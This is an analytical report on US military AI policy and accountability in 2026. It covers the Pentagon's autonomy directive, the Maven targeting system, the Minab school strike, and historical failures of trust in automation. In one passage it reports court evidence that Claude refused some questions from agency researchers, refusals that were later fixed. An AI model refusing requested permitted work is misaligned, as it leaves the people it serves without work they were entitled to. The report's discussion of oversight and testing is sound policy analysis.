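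Kane and Chaudhry complain that Trump made no office responsible for ensuring that AI systems are reliable and directed no funding to it. This is partly fair, but the memorandum does tell the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to draft standard test methods within 120 days. It also calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it. Kane and Chaudhry are less accurate when they write that the memorandum requires the military to deploy new models within a month. The one-month target comes from Hegseth's January strategy, and Trump asked only that models be available "without delay".

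The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which covers how an agency detects and repairs failures, but doesn't use the term elsewhere. The drafters may have cut a passage on failures or moved it to the classified annex.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. According to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, Adevărul's Romanian account of a Washington Post story, the Pentagon had not published a new directive by the end of the month. None seems to have appeared by early December, and no official has publicly explained the delay.

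Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the directive's senior reviewers. *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, quoted him in November as saying, "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level. Period." This is close to the wording of the 2023 directive, so the phrase may survive the revision, but Michael didn't define "appropriate" either.

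### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report, quotes his view that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". This belief, too, is mainly about how slowly the Pentagon adapts and buys weapons.

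Cost was another reason. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the command's start date. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more on stopping cheap weapons, or on replacing what they destroy, than the weapons cost. Hegseth called the effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers beat a larger French army, though Vincent notes that France later won the war.

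For now the project mostly affects who advises on spending. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the project's small staff can recommend how to divide investment in autonomy and will test a new way of buying it. Trump could create the command on his own, but some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants for it may require legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not pass it this year.

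In a letter of 19 October, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems they expand and which they cut. If they keep that promise, poor results could correct a mistaken belief about a weapon. Measures of speed and use can't do that. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that the letter gives no start date for operational testing.

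### Caution from a commander and from Congress

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops have to "be very careful" about how they bring AI into lethal operations. AP reports that he could imagine AI choosing targets, but only if people were confident it would "deliver violence only where we intend".

Bradley and Hegseth may expect much the same future, but Bradley made his support conditional on the machine's accuracy, and Hegseth's ranking of risks includes no such condition. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told AP that commanders want to avoid friendly fire, civilian deaths and wrongly identified targets. She also said the public tends to underestimate how cautious the military is about new technology.

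In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules that would put some of this caution into law, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The rules would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but would still allow its use in nuclear targeting.

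These rules would make the directive's phrase about "appropriate levels" of judgement more specific. They would also write the senior review into law, so the Barrier Removal Board would have no power over it. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it was not trying to slow the military down.

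The rules may not pass. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9, but a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed in July. The House had passed its own bill, and by mid-November staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal behind the Senate rules, is in line to chair the committee. He could then reintroduce the rules.

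### The dispute with Anthropic

In his January strategy, Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company had been the first to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted both limits removed.

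Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered frontier AI systems "not reliable enough" to power them (Fortune, 2026). He also objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it undemocratic, which better software would not change.

The Pentagon did not argue that Claude was reliable enough. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the Pentagon wanted AI weapons that "operate without human involvement", Common Dreams reports. In a post on X quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said the Pentagon's request would stop Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations". If officials had no plans for such weapons, they were objecting mainly to a company setting the limits. Their fear of disrupted operations makes sense in the threshold model, where a refusal in the middle of an operation is like a decision that comes too late.

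Both sides were therefore worried about reliability. Amodei, who knew more about the model, thought it would make mistakes if it acted alone. Officials, who knew more about the missions, thought it might refuse to act when they needed it. Each side probably had other motives too. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution, and officials may have wanted to show other suppliers that the government sets the terms.

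Hegseth announced in late February that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and issued the formal decision on 3 March. AP reports that the decision ended a $200 million contract and barred other contractors from working with the company. Anthropic sued under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

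Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable. The judges relied partly on reports that researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions it would not answer, and partly on Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The second piece of evidence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since fixed the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery.

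A reasonable belief may still be false, and it may not have caused the decision. Seventeen former national security officials argued in October that the decision "came first, with rationales supplied after the fact". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they cited the four days between Hegseth's announcement and his formal finding. The order of events supports them only weakly, because an official can hold a belief before completing the paperwork. Several signatories held senior posts under Biden, so they may have political motives.

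The military's use of Claude is better evidence. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used it, through Maven, to help generate targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, within days of the designation. Commanders evidently did not expect it to fail, though they may have had no time to replace it. The former officials also say that the Pentagon is still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber skills. Both suggest that the dispute was more about control than about whether the model works.

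The case is ongoing. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### The UN talks in Geneva

Expecting AI to change war quickly can also lead people to support binding limits. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that advances in AI make rules on autonomous weapons more urgent. President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September that the war in Ukraine should end before AI begins to influence battlefield decisions by itself, which he thought could happen as early as 2027.

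Earlier that month, diplomats met in Geneva to work on a draft of international rules. According to Adevărul, the United States and Russia spent about 15 hours on the last day pressing for changes, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room. They got the other delegations to remove a requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI before an attack. The delegations also removed a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and a passage on ethical considerations.

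Adevărul notes that the 2023 directive contains several provisions similar to those American diplomats opposed. The US government may be willing to follow such rules as long as it can change them, or it may be planning to weaken its own directive. The State Department did not comment. The new directive will be the best evidence of which explanation is right.

In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to tv3.lt's *Rusija ir Ukraina jau išbando, o JT ieško būdų apriboti*. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, described China's position as carefully maintained ambiguity.

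The vote doesn't show why each state supported the resolution, and many of the 163 supporters have no such weapons to give up. But only 30 of the UN's 193 members did not vote for it, including those eight countries. That leaves 22 others, so at least nine of America's 31 NATO allies must have voted in favour. These allies plan for many of the same wars as the United States and have access to much the same forecasts, so a forecast of faster war can't by itself explain the American vote.

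A belief about rivals explains it better. Trump wrote in June that rivals ignore human oversight. A government that believes this will also expect its rivals to break a treaty, which is a reason to automate in the game with two governments. But when the United States and Russia oppose the same limits, each gives the other more reason to expect automation.

The last talks of the year took place in Geneva in November, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particularly harmful arms. The United States had proposed a non-binding document within five years, while the ICRC and campaign groups wanted the work finished in one. A News reports that states agreed to develop an instrument over two years and to decide later whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted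 that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately.

### Did the beliefs cause the policies?

The belief that rivals will delegate more to machines cannot by itself explain why the rules changed in 2026, because it had hardly changed since Work expressed it a decade earlier. Biden's 2024 memorandum also warned that the United States could lose ground to competitors if it acted too slowly, but he responded with safeguards as well as faster adoption. In December 2024 his administration also voted for a milder UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. The new administration's dislike of regulation probably explains more of the change in the rules.

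Party politics can't explain everything, though. The Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted rules written largely by Democrats. It also proposed a robotics command in June, more than three months before Hegseth announced his. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the military for being slow to apply "lessons from modern battlefields". The belief that the Pentagon adapts too slowly therefore seems sincere and widely held, but those who hold it disagree about which safeguards to keep.

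The proven usefulness of drones is enough to explain why the Pentagon would order more of them. Michael said that the war in Ukraine had caught the Pentagon "flat-footed". He put the American stockpile at about 500,000 drones, compared with the 8 to 10 million that Ukraine expects to build in 2026. An official could order more drones after seeing those numbers, without holding any belief about machine speed.

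Usefulness is a weaker explanation for the plans to use AI in targeting. Hegseth issued his strategy before the Iran war, so he can't have based it on results from that campaign. Michael said in November that the military still relies more on intelligence reports, satellite images and human investigation than on AI to develop targets. But he had a reason to play down AI's role, because an American strike planned partly with an AI system had already hit a girls' school in Iran.

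The companies that sell AI and drones can profit from these policies and may also influence what leaders believe. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, belong to Project Meridian, a Pentagon group that studies the future of war. Both men's companies sell to the military. If they persuade officials that the next war will depend on autonomy, industry interests will help explain both the policies and the beliefs behind them.

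Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, argues in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the June memorandum is meant to manage the government's dependence on AI that it did not build and can't easily give up. This is a better explanation than industry interests, which don't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, one of the largest developers. It would account for the memorandum's requirement that no company be able to disable or alter a system without the government's approval, and for the administration's request for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

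There is less evidence that the Pentagon wanted to save manpower. Maven may let far fewer people do the work of a large targeting staff, but neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum sets a goal for cutting staff. The November memo on the new command requires the services to create careers in robotics, which will need people.

Two rules in the January strategy are the clearest evidence of belief. One demands new models within 30 days, and the other calls for a review of the funding of exercises that leave out AI. A fear of falling behind explains both well, whereas an official who wanted only a bigger budget or fewer regulations would not have needed either. Hegseth may also have wanted to look decisive, but he could have done that with rules that were easier to meet.

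Congress may soon provide a better test. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration requested $53.6 billion to expand drone production in a separate $350 billion spending package. The House has adopted a budget plan that allows only $60 billion for defence in such a package, and Defense Daily reported in December that the effort seemed to have reached a dead end. If the money doesn't arrive, Pentagon leaders will have to decide whether to pay for the drones by cutting ships, aircraft or something else they value. If they do, they probably believe what they have said about autonomy, or have seen enough from Ukraine to be convinced. If they cut the drones instead, the available money probably mattered more than their belief.

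## How use in war confirms or corrects belief

War can show leaders whether they were right about a system, but they learn about its speed and output much sooner than about its mistakes. A commander knows within a day how many targets the software proposed and how fast the staff struck them. Finding out that a strike hit the wrong building may take months, and people may then disagree about whether the software, the data or the staff caused the mistake. If leaders judge a system mainly by the early figures, their confidence will grow faster than the evidence warrants.

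### Why early results can mislead

The threshold model gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose a machine is right 90 per cent of the time but would need to be right more than 93.5 per cent of the time to replace a person. In 1,000 strikes it makes 100 errors. If only 10 of them are discovered, the machine appears to be 99 per cent accurate, because undiscovered errors are counted as successes. About 65 errors would have to be discovered before a leader could see that delegating was a mistake.

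Trying a system in person can have the same effect. In their 2024 study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. He praised it in an email and admitted he had driven past exits because he was busy with emails and calls. Within weeks, another driver died in a collision after Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. McNeill's impression of his own drives may have been accurate, but he couldn't learn from a few good drives how often the system would miss a trailer.

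People can hold on to a false belief after errors surface if the cause of the errors is disputed. Kahn and colleagues also cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those who trusted the software took the shortfalls it reported as evidence of theft, so they blamed the branch managers instead of the system.

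Use in war could also make leaders trust a system too little, because a wrong strike that kills children is news around the world, while nobody reports the wrong strikes that software prevented. The hypothesis is therefore about when leaders learn about successes and errors. It would be wrong if they usually learned about errors as quickly as successes, or waited for error data before expanding a system's use.

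### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly tracked a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. In 2024 Kahn and colleagues wrote that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information", but in their 2026 paper on West Point cadets they wrote that the crew rejected it. The first explanation calls for a better display, and the second for giving crews a reason to trust the system.

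Recent experience had also taught American captains to fear waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired at the jet. A year later, captains in the Gulf had a vivid example of the danger of holding fire, but no comparable example of firing at the wrong aircraft.

The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended redesigning the displays so that a captain could see the most important information without searching for it. The Office of Naval Research then paid for a long research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which tested new displays and ways of training teams.

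The inquiry seems to have had less effect on what the Navy taught about identifying aircraft. Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, which warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. If time was short and an aircraft did not give the correct response, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy".

The Army's Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their missiles destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. Army guidance made automatic mode the default because the Army believed crews would have very little time to stop a ballistic missile.

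Kahn and colleagues also trace the crews' trust to Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War. That success was less certain than it looked. President George H. W. Bush said during the war that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scud missiles they engaged. In 1992 congressional auditors found that only about 9 per cent of engagements were backed by the strongest kind of evidence that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead. The true rate may have been higher, since a lack of such evidence doesn't prove that the Patriot failed. But even a perfect record against Scuds would not have shown that Patriot could recognise friendly aircraft.

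In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Patriot's way of operating, which suited heavy missile attacks, was therefore a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control, and improving the identification of friendly aircraft.

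The Patriot case only partly fits the hypothesis. Trust in the system had grown from early results that seemed better than the evidence justified, but the errors of 2003 came to light almost immediately because the victims were on the same side. Even so, a second shootdown followed ten days after the first. Simply trusting machines less was not the remedy, because Navy crews had learned to rely on their own judgement and had still shot down an airliner.

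### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

When an army's errors harm people on the other side, it has to look for those errors to find out about them. Israel used two decision-support systems in Gaza after October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender rates how likely people are to be militants. A few months earlier, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that an AI system, apparently Gospel, produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, when the army had previously found about 50 a year. His figures don't show how many of the targets were correct.

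Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine, for which he interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Before the army approved its wide use, staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. This check gave the approval some basis, but if the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants.

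Abraham's sources also said that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to check that the person was a man. In their 2026 paper, Kahn and colleagues call reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they argue that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. The Israeli army denies using AI to identify terrorists. It describes Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence and says that analysts examine each target independently.

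Both accounts of the reviews could be partly true. Commanders control the confidence threshold, which determines how many names reach a reviewer and how many are wrong, and the time allowed for review, which affects how many wrong names the reviewer can catch. Twenty analysts could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names in about 39 eight-hour days, so very short reviews would have been avoidable. Abraham relied on anonymous officers, and Kahn and colleagues deal with the dispute in a footnote that cites one article. The army could settle how long reviews took by releasing its logs, but it has not done so.

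Abraham's sources also said that, to save time, the army stopped its usual checks after strikes on low-ranking targets, so it did not find out exactly who had died. If that is true, commanders gave up their best way of learning whether Lavender was still right 90 per cent of the time.

### The count of strikes on Iran

The American campaign against Iran produced even more impressive totals. Kane and Chaudhry cite The Washington Post for roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes in 38 days. They also cite a book on Project Maven for the claim that the programme can now speed up targeting to 5,000 targets a day.

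These figures are hard to interpret, even as measures of speed. The 38-day total averages about 342 strikes a day, a third of the first day's number of targets, though a target may take several strikes. A campaign would be expected to start fast and then slow if planners had prepared many of the first targets in advance. Kane and Chaudhry describe the opening pace as more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whereas CSIS called it ten times what had been possible before Maven. The two comparisons must use different baselines, since the 2003 invasion also took place before Maven.

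None of the totals measures accuracy. The published figures are consistent with 99 per cent of the 13,000 strikes hitting legitimate targets, which would leave 130 that did not, and with 90 per cent, which would leave 1,300. The figures also don't separate the targets that Maven proposed from those that people had already chosen, so nobody can use them to compare the software's errors with the staff's.

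### The school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the causes. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry.

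The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, The New York Times found that targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school.

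Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. President Trump's administration had demanded an overwhelming attack, which left less time to check the list. Maven reduced work on such lists from hours to minutes. Hegseth had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. The officials didn't know whether such a review would have revealed a problem.

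The evidence about AI's part in the strike is much narrower than many headlines suggest:

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Staff used Maven to prepare the target | Officials involved in the inquiry say so |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence | The same officials say so, but it is unclear why staff expected this |
| Maven was supposed to flag such problems | Palantir denies responsibility for finding faults in intelligence |
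| An algorithm mistook the school for a military building | None; the military had classified the site years earlier |
| AI picked the site for the first day | Unclear; the officials do not say who or what recommended it |
| Claude helped to select this site | None, though Central Command used Claude through Maven in the campaign |
| AI approved the strike or launched the missiles | None |

If the officials are right, the mistake was mainly about what Maven did, so more accurate image recognition would not have prevented it. Some staff thought the software was checking the age of the intelligence, which apparently nobody had set it up to do. This resembles an error of omission, since those staff would have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the data,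 but that users often expect things the contract doesn't promise.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, which is compatible with the officials' account. The officials may want to spread the blame. They also listed old intelligence, haste and staff cuts, so even if their account is right, the school might not have survived if planners had worked without Maven.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike and another American strike the same day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, were war crimes. In the Minab case, the mission criticized the failure to verify the target. That failure would be the same in law whether staff had relied on software or on an old paper file.

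The Minab strike supports the hypothesis about timing, at least for the public. The Washington Post had reported the pace of the campaign by 4 March, but details of the inquiry did not emerge until 21 September. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the administration tried to blame Iran until weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. In July, Trump still said that nobody might ever be able to say what had happened. In the meantime, the Pentagon made Maven a program of record and approved its new targeting doctrine.

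Leaders may not have been equally uninformed. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, so senior officials may have known about the error while they expanded the system. They may also have reasonably concluded that old data was the real problem. Much of the expansion also follows from the strategy Hegseth issued in January, before the war. Nobody has published a measurement of leaders' confidence in Maven before and after Minab, which would be the most direct test.

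### Approval and judgement at the September hearing

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university ethics centre. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they told the commission a person's approval may not be enough to keep decisions under human control.

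*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), the official notice of the hearing, lists no serving Pentagon official among the witnesses. The closest thing to a reply came months earlier, in the spring, when Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and added that AI was not making lethal decisions (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, 2026).

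Hegseth's statement doesn't answer the witnesses' objection, because they could accept that a person approved every strike and still doubt that the person had judged it. The law doesn't settle the matter either. Lyngaas explains that it makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI.

But the pace of a campaign is weak evidence that reviews were superficial. The first day's average of 86 seconds per target would equal the time spent on each review only if one person had approved every target. With twenty reviewers on duty around the clock, each target could have received almost 29 minutes of review, and more if the reviews had begun before the war. The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many people reviewed the targets and for how long.

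The Minab strike suggests that giving reviewers more time would not always help. A reviewer could have studied the old image for an hour and still seen no school. The reviewer needed a newer image or the analyst's note from 2019. A check that uses the same database as the original recommendation is not independent of it, and haste matters here mainly because it discourages people from looking for other sources.

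*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, an October essay from War on the Rocks, accepts the witnesses' main point but not the conclusion that armies must slow down. It argues that Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed, so allied governments should agree which judgements to leave to humans and use AI to improve the checks. The proposal is sensible for sorting data and spotting contradictions, but less convincing for planned strikes on fixed targets, where an attacker can often take more time.

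### Testing in realistic conditions

Field tests are most useful when leaders and users disagree about whether a weapon works. Early in the Second World War, American submarine crews complained that their Mark 14 torpedoes ran too deep. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed the weapon, blamed the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired through a fishing net and measured the depth of the holes. The torpedoes had run about 11 feet deeper than their settings, and the bureau soon had to admit the fault.

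That didn't make the bureau doubt the rest of the torpedo. Crews also reported that torpedoes hit ships without exploding, but it took another year and further tests, including dropping warheads from a crane, to prove that the detonator was faulty. Crews had seen the errors almost immediately, and the delay came from leaders who trusted their design more than the people using it. Errors in air strikes, by contrast, are slow to discover.

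Tests can also reveal a failure before it harms an enemy or a civilian. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Anna Hehir (2026) of the Future of Life Institute describes a recent Navy test in which a drone boat was out of human control for three minutes and capsized a tug. Hehir presents this as a warning about autonomous weapons. It is equally an argument for testing, because the Navy learned about the fault in an exercise and the Coast Guard rescued the tug's captain.

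A test of Maven's image recognition alone would probably not have revealed the danger at Minab. Testers would have had to put outdated entries into the database and see whether the staff and software together noticed them. For example, they could hide 50 among 1,000 real entries in an exercise and count how many reached the final list. This would test the relevant belief, that somebody or something was checking the age of the data.

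### Records of errors

Calculating an error rate requires records of both the errors and how often people used the system. American car regulators had enough records to examine nearly 1,000 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. According to Kahn and colleagues, they found that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more warnings. In April 2024 the regulators opened another investigation, which covered the update. The records helped correct the assumption that drivers were paying attention and let regulators check the remedy.

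The Pentagon doesn't seem to keep comparable records for AI in targeting. Hehir writes that when the department was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. If it doesn't know which strikes involved AI, it can't calculate whether those strikes went wrong more or less often than others, and supporters of AI can't prove that it saves civilians.

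Congress has taken a small step towards requiring such records. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 directs the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, including its safety and efficacy. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, warns that this could become a box-ticking exercise unless agencies define specific measures for these general terms. Because the requirement applies to intelligence agencies, it may not cover a commander's decisions about which targets to strike.

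Maven may now produce some of the missing data. After Minab, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. Dividing the number of anomalies by the number of targets checked would give a first estimate of how much of the database is out of date, but nobody has published either number. The Straits Times reports that targeting experts have suggested a similar automatic check against public maps. Staff will now have more reason to expect Maven to flag old data, so they will need to know how much it still misses.

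### Inquiries and published results

An inquiry into a weapon's failures can also change how crews are trained to use it. In 1968 Captain Frank Ault investigated why the US Navy's air-to-air missiles so often missed over North Vietnam. He found faults in the missiles and their maintenance, and he also found that crews fired them in conditions in which they could not work. The Navy fixed what it could and opened the training school known as Topgun in 1969. Before the inquiry, Navy fighters had shot down between two and four enemy aircraft for each one they lost, depending on the count. In the last years of the war they shot down about twelve, while the Air Force, which had made no comparable change in training, stayed at about two.

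That comparison is unusually good evidence for learning from failure, since both services fought the same enemy. But it can't separate the effect of training from that of better missiles, and there were few air battles.

Inquiries can also come too late. Boeing introduced new flight-control software on its 737 Max, assuming that pilots would respond to a malfunction in a particular way. A Lion Air jet crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines jet in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Kahn and colleagues cite the American investigators' finding that the pilots had not responded as Boeing assumed. The first crash provided evidence against the assumption, but airlines kept flying the aircraft until the second.

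Journalists have often found military errors before an inquiry did. In November 2021, The New York Times described a strike that killed dozens of civilians at Baghuz. Two months later, it reported that an American strike in 2017 had badly damaged Syria's Tabqa Dam and endangered tens of thousands of people. On 27 January 2022, after these and other reports, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm, according to Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*. Lawfare found that units had routinely bypassed the normal targeting process, and it proposed audits after strikes to discourage this. Auditing randomly chosen strikes would also reveal errors that no reporter had heard about.

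These cases show that errors can stay hidden for years even without AI. They also suggest that publication can change policy quickly, although Austin was already under pressure over an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. The change did not last. The Pentagon built up its teams for preventing civilian harm after that strike, but Hegseth later cut the staff of several of them by about 90 per cent.

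The Minab inquiry has yet to have a similar public effect. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had put off a review of the intelligence behind the attack. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials planned to withhold the main report until after the elections at the earliest. The report does not seem to have appeared by early December. Both chambers' draft defence bills would try to force its release. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after the report is complete to send it to the Armed Services Committee, so officials could delay it further by keeping the investigation open.
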